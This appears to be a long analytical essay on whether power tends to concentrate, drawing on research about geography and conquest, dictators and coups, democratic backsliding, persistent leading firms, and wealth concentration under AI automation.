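Armies get weaker as they move away from home, because they have to guard and maintain a longer supply line. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose a state can field 100 units of strength at home and loses 10 for every 100 kilometres it advances. A neighbour 500 kilometres away with 60 units is safe, because the attacker would arrive with only 50. If better roads or railways cut the loss to 5 units per 100 kilometres, the attacker arrives with 75 and should win, even though neither state has become stronger at home.

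Distance can therefore keep several states independent even where every conquest makes the winner stronger. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the political scientist Robert Gilpin held that improvements in transport, communications and weapons repeatedly weakened this protection, making large empires easier to build. Better administration had a similar effect, since a ruler can control more territory when orders and officials travel faster.

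Mountains may also have mattered. The geographer Jared Diamond argued that Europe stayed divided and China united because Europe's land is more "fractured" by mountains and seas. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) tested this with a simulation that divides the map into hexagonal cells, each with its actual terrain and farming potential. Neighbouring states fight over cells, with odds that depend on their resources and the terrain between them. Either side may take a cell from the other, or the fight may change nothing. Cells can also secede.

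When the simulation included only topography, China tended to unify and Europe tended to stay divided. The same thing happened when only the productivity of the land varied, because northern China has a large core of very fertile land from which one state can outgrow its neighbours. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues therefore conclude that topography is sufficient to explain the difference but not necessary. Their findings also help answer an old objection to Diamond, that China is more mountainous than Europe, because the effect of mountains depends on whether they separate the rich farming areas from one another, not on how many there are.

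A simulation like this shows that terrain could have produced the historical pattern, not that it did. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their cases. City-states flourished on the flat land of Sumer as well as among the mountains of Greece, while the Medes united mountainous Iran. The Aegean helped keep the Persians out of Greece, but the Romans used the Mediterranean as a transport route.

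### Simulated worlds

Political scientists have run more abstract contests of this kind on computers since the 1970s. In these agent-based models, each state follows simple rules, and the researcher observes the outcome. Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built an early one in 1977, in which states on a board of hexagons could attack neighbours when they expected to win, and the victors took territory. Some runs ended with one state holding the whole board. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended the model in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), varying settings such as the losses from war, the division of spoils and the rules for choosing allies. Depending on the rules, either several states survived for a long time or one absorbed the rest.

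Lars-Erik Cederman reported in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997) that strong defences and defensive alliances, which might be expected to protect a balance of power, made a single winner more likely in some of his simulations. They kept most states small, so when one state did break through and start to grow, no other large state existed to stop it. Where conquest was easier, several large states tended to grow at the same time and hold one another in check. A plan to prevent dominance by protecting weak states may therefore also need a few strong states that can check one another.

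In each of the models, repeated war can leave one state in control without anyone having planned it. The models don't provide a probability for this because the result depends on settings the researchers chose rather than measured.

### One state for the whole world

No state has ever dominated the whole world, but for most of history none could have tried, because the world's states did not yet compete in a single system. Wilkinson lists eighteen large social systems that each had, at some time, their own wars and diplomacy. The systems of Egypt and Mesopotamia merged around 1500 BCE, and the combined system later absorbed nearly all the others. East Asia joined it between the First Opium War (1839–1842) and the First World War.

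These mergers repeatedly ended the dominance of regional hegemons. In 1800 China's rulers had no equal in East Asia, and by 1900 they were dealing with half a dozen stronger powers from elsewhere. A state that comes to dominate the present global system can't lose its position this way, because no other system is left to merge with it. No state has yet dominated the global system, but the system is too young for that to prove much.

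Levine and Modica's theory predicts that a world without outsiders should tend towards hegemony. In 2013 they nevertheless thought the United States and China were unlikely to achieve it, because the oceans are still a formidable military obstacle. They hoped that the United States would prevent hegemony in Eurasia, as they believe England did in Europe, and noted that its population is about as large relative to Eurasia's as England's was to the continent's. In that case the protected outsider would also be the strongest single state, which England usually was not.

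Others have tried to forecast world unification from long trends. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BCE, most of them villages or small groups of villages. There are about 200 today. Carneiro extended the trend and projected a single world state around 2300. The political scientist Rein Taagepera used the sizes of large states over five thousand years and projected a date more than a thousand years later.

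These forecasts depend heavily on the curve fitted to the decline. A fall from 600,000 units to 200 in three thousand years means that the number halved about every 260 years. At that pace, going from 200 to one would take almost another two thousand years. Carneiro's date is much earlier because he expected the decline to keep accelerating, but in recent times the number of states has grown. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonial empires broke up. Most of the long decline also consists of villages losing their independence to chiefs and kings, which is weak evidence about whether one nuclear power could absorb another.

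In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt based his prediction on a cause rather than an extrapolated trend. He argued that people and states want to be recognized as equals and will eventually fight if they are denied it. As weapons become more destructive, such fights become intolerable, so states move from rivalry to shared rules, then to collective security, and finally to a common authority with a monopoly on legitimate force. He thought this would probably take one or two centuries. Such a world state would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but it would form because states gave one another guarantees, without any country needing to outgrow the others.

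Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that Wendt's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Wendt's own view that states' identities and interests depend on what people make of them. If people can choose what their states want, they can also refuse to merge them. The fear of destruction might equally lead states to settle for deterrence, as the nuclear powers have done so far. A state that already enjoys more than equal recognition also has an obvious reason to resist a system that would take away its privileges.

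## Do rulers who gain power go on to gain all of it?

Even if one state dominated all the others, its ruler would hold all the power only if he or she no longer depended on generals, ministers and party chiefs. A ruler has some advantages over them, such as making appointments, commanding the police and spending public money, and can use each of these powers to gain more of the others. Some rulers have gained almost unchecked personal power this way, but others have lost office within months.

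### Small steps and the threat of a coup

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), the political scientist Milan Svolik modelled how a dictator shares power with a ruling coalition, meaning the allies whose support keeps the dictator in office. No court can enforce the arrangement, so if the dictator starts taking more, the allies' only remedy is to threaten a coup.

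A dictator who took everything at once would provoke a coup while the dictator's allies could still win it. Small steps are safer, such as putting a cousin in charge of the secret police one year and enlarging the palace guard the next. Each step may have an innocent explanation, and the allies see only part of what is going on. Every step they fail to punish also makes a later coup less likely to succeed, so the threat of one restrains the dictator less.

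Some invented numbers show where this can lead. Suppose an ally who does nothing keeps a post worth 10. A successful coup is worth 30 to the ally, and a failed one is worth minus 10, because it ends in prison. A coup with a 50 percent chance of success is therefore worth 10 on average, the same as doing nothing, so the ally will join only if the chance is higher than that. Suppose it is 70 percent now and falls by 5 points with each step the dictator takes unpunished. After four steps it is down to 50 percent, so the ally will no longer join a coup, and the dictator can take the rest of the power openly.

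If the allies have a 25 percent chance of noticing each step and strike as soon as they notice one, the dictator has a 32 percent chance of completing all four steps unnoticed. There is a 24 percent chance that the allies strike and lose, leaving the dictator free to purge them, and a 44 percent chance that the dictator falls. One dictator can therefore be in exile after a year while another, equally ambitious and with equally strong allies, stays in power for decades.

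*And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012) calls a dictatorship contested as long as the dictator's allies can credibly threaten a coup, and established once they no longer can. Its main example of the transition is Stalin's rise. An established dictator can overrule all the allies combined, and so dominates the ruling group. The dictator does not yet dominate the whole society, since a crowd or a foreign army might still overthrow the regime.

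The model also explains why coups happen even when a dictator has kept to the bargain. The allies can only guess what the dictator is doing, and if they ignored every suspicious sign, the threat of a coup would deter nobody. So they sometimes have to act on suspicion.

One weakness of this account is that purges are seldom secret, since the other generals know when one of them disappears. A ruler may therefore rely more on timing than on concealment, and strike when the allies are briefly unable to act together. This can happen in the weeks after a failed coup, when some of the plotters are in prison and the remaining allies distrust each other. This version still has a threshold, but the allies can see the ruler approaching it and still be unable to respond.

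If secrecy matters, anything that makes a ruler's conduct easier to observe should help the ruler's allies. Regular meetings of a party committee or a council of ministers let the allies compare what they know. A dictator may even welcome such a body, since better-informed allies have less reason to attack over a mistaken suspicion.

### How dictators lose office

Svolik's data support the idea that allies are the main danger. Of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War, 205 fell to coups by insiders. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy removed 30, 20 were assassinated, and 16 fell to foreign intervention. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or conventions. Almost half involved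 the military, and about a third involved open violence.

The longer a ruler has been in office, the lower the risk of a coup. This could be because surviving rulers become established, but the risk could also fall if no ruler ever gained any power. If half of all new dictators are weak and face a 20 percent risk of a coup every year, and the other half are strong and face a 5 percent risk, the average risk in the first year is 12.5 percent. Ten years later most of the weak ones have gone, and the average risk among the remaining rulers is about 7 percent, although no survivor's own risk has changed. The falling risk is therefore only weak evidence that power accumulates.

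The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of rulers. In *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, Zhu (2024) finds that leaders who stage an "autocoup", improperly extending their own stay in office, last longer than leaders who came to power by a coup. An autocoup may well make a ruler safer, but a ruler has to be fairly secure already to succeed at one.

Attempts that fail early are a more serious gap in the data. If a president proposes a new security force and the army chiefs quietly refuse, a dataset would show an uneventful year. Historians may learn of the attempt decades later from memoirs or archives. Successful power grabs leave obvious traces, such as abolished offices and dead rivals. So nobody can calculate what fraction of attempts succeed, and the known cases probably make success look more common than it is.

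### Measuring personal rule

In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz tried to measure how far each dictator personally controlled the regime. They didn't use years in office as the measure of power, because a figurehead can last a long time. They asked eight questions about every dictatorship in each year from 1946 to 2010. Did the dictator personally control the security services, appointments to high office, promotions in the army and membership of the ruling party's top committee? Did that committee merely approve the dictator's decisions? Had the dictator purged officers without a proper trial, created a loyal paramilitary force or founded a new party? A statistical model combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1.

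A score near 1 means that the dictator had about as much personal control as any in the data, not that they held all the power in the country, let alone outside it. Because the researchers score each year separately, they can follow a single ruler's rise, which a fixed label such as "military regime" would hide.

In their account, much depends on the group that first seized power. Members of a disciplined army or party could bargain with the leader together and keep their share of power, but if the group was split into factions, the leader could buy off or remove them one at a time. In 2017, Frantz, Wright and the political scientist Andrea Kendall-Taylor estimated that 23 percent of dictatorships were under personal rule in 1988 and about 40 percent in more recent years. Personal rule has become more common, but in most dictatorships a party, an army or a royal family still limits the leader.

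Dictators with more personal control tend to stay in office longer, but their regimes are less likely to outlive them. The same measures produce both effects. For example, removing every capable rival makes the ruler safer but leaves nobody able to take over.

Personal rule also gives rulers a strong reason to keep seeking more power. Two-thirds of personalist dictators who lose power end up in prison, in exile or dead, according to *How Tyrants Fall*. Former allies could promise a ruler a safe retirement, but such a promise is hard to believe because the ruler couldn't enforce it after giving up power. Hobbes's argument that people seek more power to secure what they have fits these rulers especially well.

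### China since 2012

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, China's senior leaders came to share power under arrangements meant to prevent a return to personal rule, and this system lasted for more than three decades. The World (2022) describes research by Leber and colleagues on three changes of leader since Mao, and stresses the role of the "old guard", established figures with long experience and loyal followers. They can constrain a leader if they trust one another enough to act together.

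Xi Jinping became head of the Communist Party and of the armed forces in November 2012. His anti-corruption campaign punished well over a million officials, including Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief who had sat on the party's highest committee. In 2018 the legislature abolished the president's two-term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. In 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader and filled the highest committee with his associates. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of two vice-chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces.

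These steps were mostly public, but the purpose of the early ones was unclear. Corruption was widespread and the campaign was popular, so an official in 2013 could not easily tell a clean-up from a purge. By 2018 Xi was acting openly and met no visible resistance, which fits Svolik's model of an established ruler. The expulsions of 2025 are harder to interpret, because Xi had promoted several of the officers himself. He may have felt free to remove anyone, or found that he could not rely even on people he had chosen.

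### Elected leaders who weaken the checks on them

Elected leaders start with less power than dictators, but they too can gain it in steps, many of them legal. In El Salvador, each step removed a person or a rule that could have blocked the next. President Nayib Bukele's party won control of Congress and replaced the judges of the highest court. Bukele then won a second term in 2024, although the constitution banned immediate re-election, and in 2025 Congress abolished presidential term limits.

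V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg, has made the best-known attempt to count such cases. It asks thousands of experts to rate every country's political institutions, and records an episode of decline when small yearly falls in a country's score for electoral democracy add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found 44 countries in decline at the end of 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those had already become autocracies. Only 18 countries were becoming more democratic.

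The proportion that break down is higher over a longer period. In a policy brief of January 2025, the V-Dem Institute counted 99 episodes of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, and democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent of them. Since 1994 it has broken down in 41 of the 49 episodes with a known outcome. The figure of 15 out of 28 is lower mainly because it includes unfinished episodes, several of which had barely begun.

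The 80 percent figure may overstate an elected leader's chance of escaping the checks on office, because it excludes attempts that courts, voters or colleagues stop before the score has moved by 0.1. Suppose that 100 leaders try, that 60 fail before that point, and that democracy breaks down in 32 of the other 40 countries. The recorded rate of breakdown is then 80 percent, but only 32 percent of the attempts have succeeded. The real number of early failures is unknown, but the V-Dem Institute reports that 54 percent of democracies have had no such decline since 1994, which suggests that many checks hold or that many leaders never test them.

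Breakdown is also often temporary. Democracy returned after a breakdown in 46 percent of all the episodes that the V-Dem Institute counted. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) also includes declines that began in autocracies. It found that 48 percent of all episodes since 1900 turned around, and 70 percent of those in the last thirty years. In 93 percent of these turnarounds, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy.

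Most reversals come early, on average about five years after the decline began, or roughly one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its earlier level after more than ten years of decline. Time probably helps the incumbent, who can gradually replace judges, election officials and the owners of television stations. But countries with strong courts and a united opposition are also likely to reverse the decline sooner, so those still in decline after ten years may have had weaker courts or a more divided opposition from the start.

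These leaders usually lose office through elections. In Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023, broad coalitions defeated the governing side before democracy had broken down. So it matters which checks a leader weakens first. By V-Dem's measure, Congress's constraints on the US president weakened by about a third in 2025, while elections remained largely unaffected. A president in that position has gained power over the rest of the government but can still lose office at the next election.

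A new government does not always give up the powers its predecessor took. In Zambia, the opposition won the 2021 election and restored democracy the following year, but the new government then attacked press freedom too, and by 2025 V-Dem again rated the country an autocracy. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, and found that almost all failed to sustain their recoveries. They argue that this is partly because new governments have reasons to keep the powers they inherit. If so, an office can keep gaining power even as its holders change.

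A loss of democracy does not always put more power in one person's hands. Peru is one of the 44 countries V-Dem counts as in decline, yet it has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021. Some observers blame its legislature, which has gained power at the expense of everyone else. V-Dem's totals also include military coups, after which a group of officers may govern together. The totals are therefore much more useful for judging how often rulers escape control by voters than for judging how often one ruler escapes everyone's control.

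### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Even an established dictator needs other people to arrest crowds and collect taxes. Hume's remark that force is always on the side of the governed applies most directly to soldiers, who have to decide whether to obey. Nicolae Ceaușescu had led Romania for 24 years when a crowd in Bucharest began to jeer at him on 21 December 1989. The army changed sides the next day, and soldiers shot him on 25 December. People had stopped carrying out his orders, although his formal powers were the same throughout that week.

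Repression can make this dependence worse. Gehlbach and colleagues describe models in which a ruler who uses the army against protesters gives it the means to demand concessions or take over. In another model they review, the risk that lieutenants will turn traitor limits the ruler's ability to resist challengers. A capable security chief protects the ruler better than an incompetent one, but is also better able to judge when the ruler is likely to fall and switch sides in time.

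Many rulers make coups harder to organise by dividing their forces into rival units that watch one another and by promoting officers for loyalty rather than skill. These measures also tend to make an army worse at fighting wars. A ruler who gains power at home this way may lose some abroad, which makes it harder for one person to dominate both a state and its neighbours.

Money creates a similar dependence. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but had to recall it in 1640 because he needed new taxes to pay for an army to fight the Scots. Parliament demanded limits on his authority, and within two years the two sides were at war. A ruler with oil revenue depends less on taxpayers, and one who can hire foreign troops needs fewer citizens as soldiers. But that ruler still needs engineers to produce the oil and money to pay the troops. Until now, rulers have only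 been able to exchange one set of supporters for another, although advanced AI might eventually do much of the work those supporters do.

### What happens when the ruler dies

Supporters obey partly because they expect future rewards, and a dying ruler can't deliver any. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) tests this with a new dataset on leaders' health. Its starting theory is that every leader depends on a winning coalition, the group whose support is enough to hold office. If that group is small, as in most autocracies, the leader can pay its members with private benefits such as monopolies and well-paid posts. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that in such systems, expecting a leader to die soon greatly increases the likelihood of an overthrow. The leader's power can therefore start to decline well before death, which gives dictators a good reason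 to hide their illnesses.

Naming a successor would reassure supporters about their future, but it puts the ruler at risk. The heir stands to gain from the ruler's early death, and ambitious officials have a reason to shift their loyalty to the heir in advance. For this reason, many dictators name no one, and their deaths then set off a contest for power. Hereditary monarchy eases the problem if the heir is the ruler's eldest child, who is usually young enough to wait and doesn't need to fight for the position.

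A ruler's death usually ends the personal rule but not the regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92 percent of these cases. Those around the ruler have a common interest in keeping their positions, and they often agree to share power because none of them is yet strong enough to take it all. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk, whom Svolik quotes, classifies only Stalin's rule as a dictatorship and the rest of Soviet history as oligarchy.

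But the secret police, the censorship and the habit of obedience outlast the dictator, and a successor who wins control of them can rebuild personal rule faster than the first dictator built it. In North Korea, the Kim family has passed personal rule from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. Kim Jong Un was in his twenties when he inherited power, and within two years he ordered the execution of his uncle, one of the most powerful men in the country.

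## Do leading firms and large fortunes keep pulling ahead?

A company can outlive its founder, and a fortune can pass to heirs without a succession struggle, one of the events that most often interrupts a ruler's rise. Tax offices and stock exchanges have also kept records on firms and fortunes for a century or more, so there is better evidence on whether the leaders pull ahead than there is for rulers.

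### What extends a firm's lead and what wears it away

A large firm can spread its fixed costs over more sales. If designing an engine costs $1 billion, the design adds $100 to the cost of each engine for a firm that sells 10 million and $1,000 for a firm that sells 1 million. Firms also learn by doing. In many industries, unit costs fall by about 20 percent each time a firm's total past output doubles, so a firm that has made four times as many units as its rival can produce at 64 percent of the rival's cost. Network effects draw new customers to whichever firm already has the most, as with the messaging services in the balls-and-bins model. A leading firm can also use its profits to buy firms it sees as emerging threats.

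A leader's advantage from experience shrinks as followers gain experience too. Suppose the leader has made 400,000 engines and the follower 100,000, and each makes another 100,000. The leader now has only 2.5 times the follower's experience, and its cost per engine is about 74 percent of the follower's, up from 64 percent. It keeps its full advantage only if it keeps outselling the follower four to one.

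Followers can also hire the leader's engineers, take its products apart or wait for its patents to expire. This spread of techniques from leaders to followers, called technological diffusion, may have slowed. *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* identifies slower diffusion as the main reason American business has become less dynamic, and reports that the firms with the most patents account for a growing share of new patents.

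### Who has more to gain from the next invention?

A new invention can overturn any of these advantages, so it matters who makes it. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that the inventor would often be the incumbent, the firm that already dominates the market. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year and somebody could patent a competing product. If a newcomer gets the patent, competition lowers prices and leaves the incumbent with 40 and the newcomer with 30. The patent is worth 30 to the newcomer but 60 to the incumbent, whose profits would otherwise drop from 100 to 40. The incumbent will outbid the newcomer, and may never use the patent. The same result holds whenever one monopolist earns more than two competitors would together.

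Gilbert and Newbery treated research as an auction, in which whoever spends more is sure to win. A year later Reinganum, in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, assumed that nobody knows when research will succeed, and found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and usually loses its position. Suppose a new product would wipe out the old one and be worth 1,000 to its inventor, and the incumbent earns 40 a year from the old product until someone invents the new one. If each firm has a 10 percent chance of success per year and discounts the future at 10 percent, then before the discovery the incumbent's position is worth about 467 and the challenger's about 333, leaving research costs aside. Immediate success would add 533 to the incumbent's value and 667 to the challenger's, so the incumbent has less reason to invest. Yasuda (2011) calls this the "replacement"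 effect, because an incumbent that succeeds replaces one monopoly product with another.

The replacement effect can disappear if anyone is free to join the research race. In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro models a race in which the incumbent commits to a research budget first. A bigger budget discourages outsiders from entering, so the discovery comes no sooner and the incumbent's existing profits don't end any earlier. The incumbent then has more reason to invest than any outsider. Etro concludes that a lasting monopoly may be a sign of open competition, and that hidden barriers to entry may exist where the leader constantly changes.

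Even when a newcomer wins the race, the market may go back to a single owner. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that firms can sell patents. The more efficient researcher then wins, but one of the two firms, not necessarily the winner, ends up with both products. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, expect the newcomer to license its invention or sell itself to the incumbent. In the first example, one owner of both products earns 100 and two competitors earn 70 between them, so a sale creates 30 to share. A small firm's breakthrough may therefore strengthen the leader, unless the authorities block the deal.

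These models all concern a single invention. In 1993 Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied two firms that compete indefinitely, and found that the gap between the firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their joint profits. Suppose two equal firms earn 30 each, while a leader earns 80 and a follower 5. A firm gains 50 by pulling ahead and its rival loses only 25 by falling behind, so the first tries harder and the gap tends to widen. If equal firms instead earn 45 each, a leader 60 and a follower 15, the leader gains only 15 and the follower loses 30, so the gap tends to close. The cost of the effort can outweigh this tendency.

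Most studies find that established innovators keep innovating. Kiedaisch cites a survey of 33 empirical papers, of which 25 found high persistence and only two found little. But a firm can innovate every year and still lose its market to one that innovates more.

### Large firms have gained more than any one firm has

Large companies have become much more important in the American economy. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax records to show that the largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent in 2018. The share of the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent over the same period. In manufacturing, the hundred largest firms held around 20 percent of assets in 1909 and over 50 percent by the 1970s.

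The top 0.1 percent consists of several thousand companies. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the very largest, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. Large companies seem to have an advantage, but it is less clear that the largest have a further one. Concentration in the whole economy also differs from power over customers. When a national chain opens a shop in a town with one local shop, national concentration rises, but the town gets more choice. Profits as a share of sales have shown no long-run trend.

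The list of the largest firms changes a good deal over time. *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) traced the 500 largest American industrial companies of 1955. Only 21 percent were on *Fortune*'s list of the thousand largest companies in 2018, and another 21 percent survived inside a firm that had bought them. If the original companies dropped out at a steady rate, half would have gone within about 28 years.

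Yet one generation of firms has stayed on top. Most of the leading manufacturers in 1917, 1955 and 2018 dated from around 1900, and their median age rose from about 30 to 60 to 100. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 began between 1880 and 1920, but only 50 of those had been among the 388 largest in 1955. The other 87 grew large enough later. Ma and colleagues can reproduce this pattern with a model in which a new technology rewards large-scale production and firms learn by doing. In the model, firms that started around 1900 got the technology before later entrants and could use it better than older firms, which were too rigid to switch. Luck then changed which companies of that generation were largest. No such generation dominates retail or wholesale, perhaps because rivals can copy a shop more easily than a factory.

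More recent figures are mixed. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, which covers 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019, finds that challengers could contest the leaders' positions about as easily at the end of the period as at the start, with some signs that this had become harder. In the United States, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 stock index made up roughly 40 percent of its value at the end of 2025, about double the top ten's share a decade earlier. But share prices reflect expected profits, and investors may be wrong about which companies will earn them.

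### Why fortunes grow and why they break up

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate because the return on capital, r, usually exceeds the growth rate of the economy, g. If a fortune earns 5 percent a year and its owner spends a fifth of that, the fortune grows by 4 percent a year. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, the fortune doubles relative to the economy in about 36 years. But if spending and taxes take 3 percentage points of the return, the fortune only keeps pace with the economy, so r above g doesn't guarantee that large fortunes pull ahead.

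Larger fortunes may also earn higher returns. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010, the endowments of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10.2 percent a year after inflation, while American university endowments of under $100 million earned about 6.2 percent. Over thirty years, the first rate multiplies money by about 18 and the second by about 6. Large funds can afford better managers and have access to investments that small ones do not. Endowments also aren't divided among heirs, as family fortunes can be.

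Families divide their fortunes among heirs. If every owner leaves a fortune to three children once every thirty years, it must grow 3.7 percentage points a year faster than the economy for each heir to hold the same share of the economy as the parent did. A 40 percent estate tax in each generation raises this to 5.4 points. Heirs may also spend the money or invest it badly. In a June 2026 podcast, the host, Patel, said old fortunes declined partly because it was hard to own a slice of everything before index funds existed, so investors could miss the small number of companies that created most of the new value. Patel suggested that the heirs of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller could otherwise have been trillionaires. This seems too high, since common estimates put his fortune at about 1.5 percent of American output in 1937, and the same share today would be around $450 billion, divided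 among many descendants.

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and deadly plagues have greatly reduced inequality. In Britain, the richest 1 percent owned around two-thirds of all wealth in 1914 and around a fifth by 1980. Pacific Standard's *The Dead Are Wealthier Than the Living* says that the Depression and the world wars destroyed the old class of heirs, but that inherited wealth is making a comeback. Piketty has since put more weight on politics. According to Conversations with Tyler, an interview programme, his later book traces rising equality to movements against aristocratic and colonial rule. The two explanations overlap, because the wars created both a need for very high taxes and public support for them.

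Wealth inequality has been rising again. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1 percent of American households held about 23 percent of household wealth in 1989 and nearly 32 percent in 2025. The *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest 0.001 percent of the world's adults, fewer than 60,000 people, own about 6 percent of all wealth, up from about 4 percent in 1995.

### If machines can replace labour

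Most economists doubted that Piketty's process could continue without limit, because capital has so far needed workers. Suppose 100 machines earn their owners 5 each, or 500 in total. If the owners build another 100 but there are too few people to operate them, each machine may earn only 2, and the total falls to 400. Meanwhile, wages rise because workers are now the scarce input, so accumulation by the rich corrects itself.

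In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI would remove this correction. They accept that Piketty was wrong about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital is a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. But if robots can do all the work, including building more robots, the second hundred machines may earn almost as much as the first hundred. The share of income that goes to owners, historically between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, would then rise towards 100 percent.

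Incomes would become at least as unequal as wealth is now. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. For the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect the income coefficient to exceed 0.75, because poorer Americans hold about half of their wealth in houses, which can't be used to make robots. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel think the income coefficient could reach 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

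Inequality would level off there if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect neither, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies closed to small savers. Such companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

The forces that once reshuffled fortunes would also weaken. Today a founder with a good idea can overtake the heirs of an older founder, but in a fully automated economy, machines that somebody owns would do the entrepreneur's work. Poor countries could no longer catch up by employing underused workers more productively. A family that squandered its money could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect rich people to respond by putting money in trusts that limit what their descendants can spend.

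They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk. The right amount comes from the Kelly rule, which maximises a fortune's long-run growth rate. For an even-money bet that wins 60 percent of the time, the rule is to stake 20 percent of one's wealth. Staking everything gives a higher average return, but a single loss wipes out the fortune. If everyone has the same opportunities and saves at the same rate, the share of the world's wealth held by people who invest roughly this way tends towards 100 percent.

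### The replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent, because fast progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value every year and savers want another 3 percent for waiting, the next machine must earn at least 33 percent a year, however many there already are. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

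This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will vanish, but it doesn't address concentration among the owners of capital. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey, whose work underlies the growth model that Albrecht uses, suggested that if people differ in patience, the thriftiest households would end up with the capital. This could happen without robots, but it requires families to stay patient forever, which real families have not done.

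Another reply is that people will always pay for human company and human work. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel about an experiment with art prints. People offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. They offered much less for a human-made print if there were 500 copies, but the number of copies made no difference to the price of an AI-made print. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* predicts that such preferences will create an economy of human work.

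Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, concedes that even a mild taste for human work could keep labour's share of income high if people tired of everything machines make. He thinks they probably won't. Enjoying human work takes time that people could spend on something better, and arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only 1.1 percent of the American economy. Some machine-made goods also keep their value because people use them against each other. If the side with the most weapons almost always wins, as when m is high in the ratio form, spending on weapons could absorb an ever larger share of income.

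Imas also doubted that the very rich want wealth for its own sake, since the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell answered that a few exceptions would be enough, because those who never tire of accumulating will save the most. He added that in the past, such people died and left their money to heirs who spent it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, raises the most basic objection in *Dos Capital*. He argues that the conclusion follows easily if humans go on owning the capital and everyone respects their property rights without limit, but he finds both assumptions implausible in a world where machines outperform people at everything. Trammell and Patel did say that they were exploring what follows from a premise. If Mowshowitz is right, human owners are less safe, but wealth is no more equal.

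### The rich, a few people, or one person

A rise in capital's share of income benefits owners as a class, but it doesn't make any owner richer relative to the others, because a person with 1 percent of the capital before the change still has 1 percent afterwards. A few owners can gain on the rest only if they save more or earn more, year after year. Trammell and Patel's argument supports this outcome, but it doesn't imply that one person will outgrow all the others who save nearly everything and follow the Kelly rule. There could be ten such people or ten thousand.

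A single winner would need a lasting advantage over the second-richest person too. Suppose someone with 1 percent of all wealth earns 12 percent a year while everyone else earns 10 percent, and nobody spends anything. That person will own half of everything after about 255 years. If faster economic growth raises the rates to 60 and 50 percent, it takes about 71 years. So faster growth could bring forward an outcome that has always been too distant to matter, but only if returns keep rising with size all the way to the top. The university endowments provide little evidence on this, since even Harvard's is small next to the largest private fortunes. Warren Buffett has long warned Berkshire Hathaway shareholders that the company's size holds back its returns. Luck could also produce a single owner, as in the yard-sale model, if people kept staking a fixed fraction of the poorer party's wealth.

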